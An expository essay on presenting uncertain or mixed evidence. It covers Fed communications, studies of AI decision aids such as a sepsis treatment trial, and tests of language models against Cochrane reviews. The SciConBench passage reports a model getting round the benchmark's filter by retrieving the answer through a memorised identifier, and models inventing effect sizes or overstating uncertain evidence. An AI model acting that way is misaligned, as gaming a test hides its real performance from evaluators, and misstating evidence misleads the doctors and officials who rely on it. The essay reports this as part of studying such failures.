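Kevin Warsh took over from Powell in May 2026. At his first meeting, the committee left the rate unchanged and unanimously agreed on a statement that *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (The Business Times, 2026) called "stripped-down". Warsh also withheld his own forecasts, so the June dot plot has 18 dots. He has long argued that such guidance commits policymakers to a path when they should respond to new data, and he set up a review of how the Fed communicates.

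In September the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 12 to 0 to raise interest rates. At its most recent meeting, which ended on 28 October 2026, the committee voted 10 to 2 to keep the range at 3.75% to 4% (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). Both dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted a quarter-point rise. Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, reported that officials had signalled that they might raise rates again before the end of the year.

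The October 2026 statement has no sentence on the balance of risks. In it, the committee reports that unemployment has changed little and inflation remains elevated, and promises stable prices. The omission mattered little this time because the employment and inflation goals no longer conflicted. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, called employment conditions "quite positive" and said the discussion had been mainly about inflation, which had been above target for nearly six years. But if hiring weakened again while prices kept rising, a statement in this form would not tell the public which risk worried the committee more.

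### Uncertainty about a single figure

Many institutions leave out such doubts because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether that fear is justified in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration or unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

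People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One of the five experiments was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website, so the result does not depend on a single group of paid volunteers.

The finding supports putting a range beside every indicator when the indicators are presented separately. The experiments were about uncertainty over individual facts, so they don't show how much readers will trust a page on which the indicators point to opposite decisions.

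*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) looked at decisions as well as trust. In three experiments, people played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide each night whether to pay to treat the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Everybody saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, and some got advice about whether to treat the roads.

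People who saw uncertainty estimates treated the roads more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act. The uncertainty estimates reduced that reluctance.

A probability helps here because the manager can compare it with a threshold set by the costs, as the doctor does when deciding whether to refer a patient. If treatment costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, the manager should pay whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. The manager can't tell from a forecast of 1°C whether the chance is above or below that.

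The game's rules set both costs in dollars, so the experimenters could tell a good decision from a bad one. The Fed has no agreed dollar value for a point of unemployment. Joslyn and LeClerc's finding therefore applies to the factual part of a mixed result, such as the chance that a rate cut will raise inflation above 3%, but it doesn't help decide how much weight to give inflation and unemployment.

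### Sources that disagree

In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred ambiguous sources to conflicting ones and thought the conflicting ones less credible, even when both left the same answers equally possible. For example, two witnesses are ambiguous if both say that a car was either blue or green, and they conflict if one says blue and the other says green.

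*A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found a similar difference across many experiments. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects on audiences or none, while disagreement among experts never had positive effects and often had negative ones.

These findings concern evidence conflict, so they apply directly to the dispute over whether a rate cut would create jobs. They apply less clearly to two advisors who accept every figure but weigh inflation differently, since neither has to be wrong. Readers may not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, though, and an AI system's report that "experts disagree about the rate cut" may make them doubt figures that nobody disputes. The system would do better to report which figures the experts agree on before it describes the disagreement.

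Smithson's result also gives institutions an incentive to be vague, because people may trust a vague statement that everybody signs more than a clear one with two dissents, even though the clear one contains more information.

Forecasts that agree can also mislead people. For *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with about 7,300 participants on how people combine advisors' forecasts. When two advisors both gave a probability of 60%, people tended to average the forecasts and stay near 60%, but when both said "likely", people more often treated the second forecast as extra support and concluded that the event was "very likely". The same happened with improbable events, and it affected later consumer decisions.

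When advisors agree, it is sometimes correct to be more confident than any one of them. If two advisors start from even odds and independent evidence moves each of them to 60%, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If they used the same evidence, the answer is still 60%. Fed policymakers read the same official statistics and hear the same staff briefing, so nine policymakers' rate projections ("dots") in favour of a rise are much weaker evidence than nine independent forecasts. An AI system that reads five reports based on one survey should give the survey's estimate once, as a number, instead of repeating "likely" for each report.

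This lesson applies to each row of a mixed result separately, not to comparisons between rows. "Inflation is likely to rise" and "unemployment is likely to rise" are forecasts of different things, and you can't reach a decision from them by applying a rule for combining probabilities.

### When an AI system expresses the doubt

Experiments with LLMs suggest that wording matters at least as much for AI advisors as for human ones. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less, felt less confident in it and got more answers right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

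*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's judgements of those answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge the answers more accurately.

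An AI advisor can express too much doubt. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word game Codenames with an AI assistant that sounded very sure, fairly sure or unsure. People trusted the fairly sure assistant most and performed best with it. However, a word game is very different from monetary policy, and the best level of confidence probably depends on how often the assistant is right.

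All three studies used tasks that the researchers could score, so "I'm not sure" could only mean doubt about the answer. The same words are ambiguous when results are mixed. A minister who reads "I'm not sure the cut is wise" cannot tell whether the system lacks data on jobs or lacks a way to weigh jobs against other goals, and might order more research when a decision about priorities is needed.

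An AI system asked about the October 2025 rate cut could separate the factual questions from the value judgment: "Staff estimate that inflation is 2.8%, against a goal of 2%. Hiring has slowed, but the shutdown has delayed the official figures, so I am less sure how weak the job market is. The committee is divided. One dissenter doubts that a cut would do much for employment, and better evidence could show whether he is right. If a cut would help, whether it is worth the extra inflation depends on how much you care about employment and inflation, and the Fed has not published a weight I could use."

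## The 2026 sepsis trial: one recommendation or several options

The sample answer about the October rate cut gives the reader evidence but no recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks AI systems should handle most difficult decisions in roughly this way, because people tend to follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a single recommendation made the largest share of good choices, even though the recommendation was often poor.

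### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always names an answer and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller's proposal came up at a talk, only three of more than 100 people in the audience preferred Bluster.

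Most AI decision aids work like Bluster, and people misuse them by accepting wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance). Designers hoped that explanations would reduce both problems, but users often pay little attention to them. An explanation that only defends the recommendation also doesn't help users evaluate the alternatives.

Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". The system narrows the options to the plausible ones and gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a mark on a patient's skin, and the system keeps three of seven possible diagnoses. For basal cell carcinoma, one of the three, it lists the mark's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor then makes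 the diagnosis.

Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person deciding has time to think. He concedes that it takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Evaluative AI is a form of separate presentation, arranged by option instead of by indicator. Miller's comparison of decision aids credits it with supporting trade-offs but not with helping to determine what the people affected value. It would list the six days as evidence for the evening clinics and the £3 as evidence against them, but the official already had both figures.

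### An AI system for treating sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines cover the first steps but leave much to the doctor's judgement when a patient also has another condition such as heart failure.

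The system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested finds the 100 past patients whose condition was most similar to the current patient's, groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours, and calculates what share of each group died in hospital. It covers twelve treatments, which combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove some) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). It recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

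Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so a mild treatment may have a low death rate because less sick patients received it. The system compares patients with similar severity scores, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

The researchers first checked the system against the records of 6,928 other patients. They estimated how well patients would have done under its recommendations by giving more weight to those whose doctors had happened to make the same choices. On a scale that combined survival with changes in severity, the system's estimated score was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

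It lost this advantage in complex cases. It scored 1.43 points below the doctors (−4.21 to +1.83) when the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below them (−6.24 to +1.38) when a patient had abnormal results in many organ systems. Neither shortfall is significant on its own, but both are significantly worse than the system's results in simpler cases. Severe illness alone made no clear difference. Clinicians had said they most wanted help with complex cases, because guidelines already cover the simple ones.

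### Three forms of advice

The experiment ran in late 2025 and used six complex cases that the researchers wrote up from real records. Each physician worked through four to six of them, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. The physician had no AI advice on one randomly chosen case and received advice on the rest in one of three randomly assigned forms.

Five experienced critical care physicians had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI system's recommendations. A choice was "optimal" if the plan chosen had the highest rating for that case.

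| Advice | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The case alone | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommendation | The plan with the lowest estimated risk of death | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | The two or three plans with the lowest risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | The one to three plans with the highest risk | 42.9% | 43.2% |

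The researchers had reason to expect the two lists to work better than they did, because earlier studies suggested that less prescriptive advice makes physicians think for themselves. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies they cite, compared one suggested alternative with several in a trial of 402 doctors.

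The only statistically significant difference between the groups was that physicians given one recommendation did better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). Their leads over physicians given options to consider (p = 0.14) and physicians given no advice (p = 0.077) could be due to chance. As with blood pressure in Oregon, the lack of a significant difference between any form of advice and none does not mean that the advice had no effect, and a gap of nine points would matter to patients if it were real.

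The researchers planned to analyse the ratings from 1 to 7 but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. Under the original plan, the one significant difference falls just below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.049). The trial is therefore fair evidence that a recommendation works better than a list of things to avoid, and weak evidence that it works better than no AI.

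### How physicians adapted poor advice

Physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have done by always following it, so many of them must have departed from it in ways that helped. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues put the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step from the recommended plan, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none.

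| Physician's choice | Without advice | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the recommendation was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the recommendation was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The first row includes some over-reliance, because physicians moved towards the recommended plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The other two rows show that they were also selective, choosing adjacent plans less often when the recommendation was good and more often when it was poor. The rise in the last row is not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the contrast between the two rows is. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

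In one case, a woman had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw the system's recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work. The system couldn't have recommended this plan, because none of its twelve treatments is conditional.

The recommendation probably helped by making some physicians reconsider. Seven wrote that the AI had led them to think harder about a case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One wrote that they "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

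The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. Whether a step away from the recommendation helps depends on where the best plan lies. If the best plan had been three steps away, the same cautious step would have helped little.

Physicians who saw options to consider were less selective and tended to choose something on the list whether the list was good or bad. When it was bad, the share choosing a listed plan rose from 1.8% without the list to 17.8% with it. Some also found the lists confusing, because the options could be very different treatments with similar estimated risks. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Five of the six physicians who made this complaint were in this group.

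Of those shown a list of options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do. When the list wrongly included a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Miller's evaluative AI would show physicians the evidence for and against each plan. Both lists in the trial showed estimated risks of death instead, so the results count against lists of options without that evidence more than against his proposal.

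### Trials of evidence for and against

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to Miller's proposal and had better results. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis were more accurate and relied less on the AI than those who saw a recommendation, though they were also slightly more likely to under-rely on it.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and chose the law each post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. For the group that saw arguments on both sides, the wrong advice gave stronger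 arguments for the wrong law.

| | Right law chosen, with one suggestion | Right law chosen, with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Only the difference in the second row is significant. Taking both at face value, suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Arguments for and against then produce more correct choices when

28*e* > 4.7(1 − *e*)

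which happens when *e* is above about 14%. A designer who knows how often a system is wrong could use this switching point to choose a format. It is only approximate, since the true loss when the AI is correct may be zero or well above 4.7 points. It also ignores time. When the AI was correct, the typical participant took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 with one suggestion. The arguments did not improve the reasons that participants wrote in their reports, either.

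The contrast with the sepsis trial may arise because a physician can improve a poor plan by changing part of it, while somebody with the wrong law has to replace it. Most of the people reporting posts were also presumably not experts, unlike the physicians.

However, expertise may not stop an AI recommendation from subtly lowering the amount of evidence people need to accept a conclusion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, and the others had one of four kinds of AI support, based on output that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that the theme was present.

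Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one person accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 42%. If half the themes are real, both are right about 70% of the time. But *c* is 0 for the first and about −0.3 for the second, who accepts themes on weaker evidence. A recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34.

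Lowering the threshold has the same effect as giving more weight to misses and less to false alarms, as in the example of the doctor's referrals. A recommendation can therefore change how people in effect trade one error against the other, without anyone choosing the change and without a visible change in accuracy. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who saw evidence but no recommendation kept about the same threshold as people without AI, but they took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

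In all these tasks, as in the trials of drug facts boxes, the researchers knew the right answer. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, in which a program works out how arguments support and attack one another. That could help a user see and challenge the reasoning, but somebody would still have to decide how strongly "it costs £3 more" counts against evening opening.

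### Keeping the evidence and changing the verdict

People at work can also keep only some parts of an AI system's report. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that the researchers built for a university's security centre, where analysts check automatic alerts for signs of an intrusion. The system gathers the evidence and drafts a report with a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and a recommended action. The researchers compared its drafts on 108 alerts with the final reports that six analysts filed.

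The analysts used all or part of the draft's text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. When they deleted a recommendation, they usually left the evidence almost unchanged.

The analysts based some of these changes on information the system didn't have. The system marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that looks suspicious in isolation but is normal on a network full of students' own devices. An official may likewise know things about a region's clinics that aren't in any database.

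Other disagreements were about how much weight to give different pieces of evidence. In seven cases the system classified the activity as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. Five of these depended on how much a sender's clean record should count against a suspicious traffic pattern. More investigation could in principle settle that question, because it is about evidence rather than goals.

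Analysts also deleted the system's statement of uncertainty on 26 of the 108 alerts. They may have had good reasons, but later readers of those reports would not learn that the system had been uncertain. An AI advisor's caveats about a policy could be lost in the same way when an official passes its advice to the minister making the decision. A condition stated in the same sentence as the verdict might be harder to drop, though Banstola and colleagues did not test that.

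Analysts rarely used the system's evidence until they could check it quickly. In the first month, when the system reported its searches as text, they used its evidence on three alerts. It then began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and over the last four weeks analysts used the evidence on nearly half of all alerts.

The analysts chose which alerts to give the system, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts. Nobody independently checked who was right, so the 67% measures agreement, not accuracy. Even so, the gap between 91% and 67% suggests that a report can be useful to people who reject its conclusion if it presents the evidence separately.

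### When survival is not the only goal

The sepsis system ranked treatments only by the risk of dying in hospital. Sivaraman and colleagues compared ways of presenting that ranking, so their results do not show that an AI system should weigh competing values for its users. Three of the physicians wrote that they wanted the advice to include goals besides survival.

In one of the six cases, a 51-year-old man with pancreatic cancer that had spread to his liver did not want resuscitation or a breathing tube, but he otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. His risk of dying in hospital covers only part of that goal. The expert panel rated how much each plan would help him. Its members may have weighed survival against time at home, but a single rating does not show how they did so.

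Adapting a recommendation is also riskier when the disagreement is about values. An official who doubts the advice to keep the clinics open five evenings a week might compromise on two. If two evenings bring two fifths of the reduction in the wait at two fifths of the cost, each day cut from the wait still costs 50p a visit. A region that values a day at more than 50p would do better with all five evenings, and one that values it at less would do better with none, so two evenings is the best choice for neither. The official needs to know the 50p figure before adjusting the recommendation.

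An earlier study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), followed six intensive care teams on their rounds and asked 25 physicians to think aloud about complex sepsis cases. The physicians saw various kinds of AI information, including predicted mortality, unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done. The study was too small to measure which kinds improved decisions, but it recorded how the physicians used them.

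The clinicians disagreed about whether mortality was the right outcome to predict. One thought it was, because "if they don't live, none of those other things matter". Another thought more about getting patients off vasopressors. A clinician in a neurological unit said that protecting the brain sometimes takes priority over the usual blood pressure targets. Changing the format of a mortality estimate would not resolve these differences.

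Simply mentioning an option also affected physicians' decisions. For a man with too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 physicians whose AI display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 went on to give them. A list of options can therefore influence an official, much as the layout of the school websites influenced parents.

When the system predicted similar mortality for different plans, some physicians felt free to follow their usual practice. One took a lack of agreement among earlier clinicians to mean that "there's probably not one right answer". But two plans with the same predicted mortality can differ in how long a patient spends on a ventilator or how well the kidneys recover. An AI advisor that finds two options equal on one indicator should name that indicator, for example by writing "no difference in predicted deaths"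 instead of "no difference".

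## Language models tested against Cochrane reviews

An AI advisor has to report each indicator correctly before anyone can weigh a mixed result, and it also has to report how certain the evidence is. To test whether large language models can do this, researchers have compared the models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which doctors widely treat as the most reliable summaries of medical evidence. In one 2025 test, the best model matched the reviewers on about 62% of questions. In a harder test in 2026, models had to find the studies themselves, and even much newer ones scored poorly.

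### How a Cochrane review reaches a conclusion

Cochrane is an international non-profit organisation with more than 30,000 volunteer authors. To write a systematic review, they start with a precise question, search for every study that meets set criteria, judge how good the studies are, and combine the results. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, put the average time for a systematic review at 67 weeks.

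A review of cholera vaccines shows how the combining works. In one trial, people who received two doses of a vaccine called Shanchol had 0.24 times the risk of cholera over two years that people on a placebo had. In a second trial the figure was 0.55. The reviewers gave the trials weights of 50.8% and 49.2% and averaged the logarithms of the two ratios:

0.508 × ln 0.24 + 0.492 × ln 0.55 ≈ −1.02

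Converting back gives a ratio of 0.36, so the vaccine cut the risk by about 64%. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.81, because the size of the benefit differed between the two trials, although both showed a benefit.

Reviewers then grade the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low, using a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the grade if, for example, the trials had weak methods, contradicted each other or included too few people. In the cholera review, they rated the two-year finding as moderate and the one-year and five-year findings as high.

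Each grade applies to one outcome, so a review can report a benefit with high certainty and a harm with very low certainty. Cochrane also advises its authors against recommending treatments, because a recommendation depends on how people value the benefits and harms. Cochrane reviews therefore present outcomes separately and carefully, which makes them a good standard for testing whether an AI system can do the same.

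### MedEvidence: the same studies and five possible answers

Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. It has 284 questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The model receives the studies the reviewers used and picks one of five answers. It gets the full text of a study where that text is free to reuse, and otherwise the abstract.

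| Correct answer | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment raises the outcome, or may raise it |
| Lower | The treatment lowers the outcome, or may lower it |
| No difference | There was no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study had the data they needed |

The researchers tested 24 models in May 2025. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, scored highest, at 62.4% (95% interval 56.4 to 68.5), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built on, and most did worse.

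Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower". Every model recognised few of the questions for which the right answer was "uncertain effect". The better models often confused it with "no difference". Some commentators on the Oregon Medicaid results made the same mistake in 2013, when they reported imprecise estimates as proof of no effect.

However, the answer key has a similar problem, because it counts "no significant difference" as "no difference". Suppose two review teams find the same wide confidence interval, but one writes "no significant difference" and the other writes that the effect is uncertain. The key would then have different correct answers for the same evidence. Some of the models' errors may therefore reflect the reviewers' choice of words, but nobody has measured how many.

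Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) published a longer version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, adding one more model and a small comparison with clinicians. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material as the models, taking about ten minutes a question. They averaged 72%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way because there were only 60 answers. The best model may have been nearly as good as a clinician working at that pace, though neither came close to matching the reviewers every time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

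### A question that every model got wrong

One question in MedEvidence concerns a trial of two rules for people in schools who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case. Under one rule they isolated for ten days, and under the other they kept attending and tested daily. The question is whether daily testing led to a higher, lower or similar rate of PCR-confirmed infection.

The reviewers called the effect uncertain because PCR results for staff were available from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used testing, and because the confidence interval was wide and consistent with no effect.

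All 24 models answered incorrectly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate of symptomatic infection under daily testing that was 0.96 times the rate under isolation (interval 0.75 to 1.22). That is the wrong outcome, because the question includes infections without symptoms. Even for symptomatic infections, the interval is consistent with anything from a quarter fewer cases to a fifth more. The model had the full text of the study, including the information about missing data, but its answer mentioned none of these problems.

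A head teacher who read "no difference" might adopt daily testing as equally safe, although the trial had left that question open.

### When no single study gives the answer

Polzak and colleagues also looked at how many of a question's studies pointed to the reviewers' answer when read alone. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did.

Studies can all agree and still lead a model to the wrong answer. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model that read them concluded there was no difference. The reviewers pooled the trials and found survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions (1.01 to 1.46).

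For example, suppose the three trials were equally large and each found a ratio of exactly 1.21. Each trial's interval would run from about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Pooling the trials would narrow the interval by a factor of √3 on a logarithmic scale, enough to exclude 1. A model that counts significant results would count zero out of three and miss the benefit that appears when the trials are pooled.

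The gap between 92% and 41% is probably exaggerated, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each study showed. When a question had only one study, the researchers were nearly comparing the model with itself. Two clinicians who did the same task agreed with the model 74% of the time. But accuracy rose with the GRADE rating, which the reviewers had set without the model, so the general pattern is likely to be real.

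Telling the models to be more critical did not solve the problem. A second prompt asked them to state each study's design, size and level of evidence before answering. It helped some of the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

Newer models seem to read individual studies well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts on structured tasks of extracting and appraising evidence from single cancer papers, but still needed to improve at identifying contradictions.

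Models also tend to repeat the claims in whatever documents they receive. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, usually giving them abstracts of the original studies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, scores fell to about 1 because the models wrote up the false findings. A person who had only those abstracts might have done the same, so this is weak evidence that models can't weigh conflicting studies. It does suggest that an official who gives an AI system a one-sided set of documents will get a one-sided summary.

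### SciConBench: finding the studies and writing the conclusion

An official who asks an AI system about a policy rarely supplies the right studies or a list of five answers. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested models without either. Their test, SciConBench, turns the stated objective of each Cochrane review into a question. The model searches the web and writes a paragraph, which the researchers compare with the review. They launched SciConBench in June 2026 and add new reviews every month. By October it had 9,214 questions.

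A model could cheat by finding the review and copying its conclusion, so the researchers filter what it can see. They remove pages from Cochrane's own sites, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, and search results published after the review. The filter removed something from 82% of the Google searches by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed the filter by using a review's memorised identifier to fetch the article from another database, and the researchers then blocked that method. For the launch, they used 268 reviews published after the main models' training data ended.

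To score an answer, an LLM splits it into single facts, and another LLM compares each fact with the review's abstract and plain-language summary. The score combines two measures:

precision = (share of facts the review supports) × (1 − share it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers three of the ten facts in the reviewers' conclusion, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.36. The best average score at launch was slightly lower.

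| Model | Date of results | Reviews | F1 without the filter | F1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | June 2026 | 268 | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | June 2026 | 268 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 268 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 185 | Not reported | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 185 | Not reported | 0.324 |
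| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 180 | Not reported | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | September 2026 | 185 | Not reported | 0.299 |

The September results cover a different set of reviews, so some of the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 could come from easier questions. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored well above the other models on the same set, which suggests that at least one model has improved.

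A true statement counts against a model if it isn't in the abstract or the plain-language summary, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that 59% of the answer was false. With the filter on, o3-deep-research wrote about 30 facts per answer, while the reviewers' conclusions averaged about 11. The reviews supported 45% of the model's facts, contradicted 6%, and neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' facts than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.481 against 0.450), but its F1 was lower because its precision was only 0.264.

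There is also no human score for comparison, so the test does not show how well a well-informed doctor with a web browser would do. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, but this shows only that the scoring method works.

The models made mistakes more often in combining evidence than in finding it. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the models' work and found errors in combining evidence in 18 of them, and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. Some models turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment worked, or gave precise effect sizes that were in none of their sources. In a separate set of answers, o3-deep-research wrote that early surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery, while the Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery may improve both.

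An LLM's answer that disagrees with a Cochrane review is not always wrong, because the review itself may be at fault. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Bobrovitz and colleagues (2025) used an LLM system called otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. The updated analyses produced newly significant results in two reviews and removed significance in one. This also suggests that LLMs do much better when they follow the steps of a systematic review than when somebody asks them for a paragraph.

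### Google's AI search features and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three products that the public or doctors use. Google AI Overview writes a summary above the search results, Google AI Mode answers in the style of a chatbot, and OpenEvidence is an AI tool for clinicians. The researchers could not filter these products' searches, so all three had access to the reviews.

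| Product (2026) | F1 | Reviewers' facts covered | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 33.6% | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35.2% | 6.2% | 59.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 51.7% | 3.0% | 50.8% |

The last column is alarming but easy to misread. A long answer has more chances to contain a contradiction, and OpenEvidence's answers contained about 30 facts each. The LLM that judged them also makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks 2% of facts as contradictions, independently of each other. The chance that a 30-fact answer contains at least one false alarm is then

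1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The rate of false alarms is unknown. But when two doctors labelled the same facts as supported, contradicted or neither, they agreed on only 69%, and the LLM judge agreed with the doctors about as often. The finding that half of the answers contradict the review is therefore uncertain.

The finding about omissions is more reliable, because the doctors agreed on 83% of the facts when judging whether an answer covered them. The two Google products left out about two thirds of what the reviewers concluded, and OpenEvidence left out nearly half. A reader can't easily spot an omission, because the answer looks complete.

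### Summaries that go further than the study

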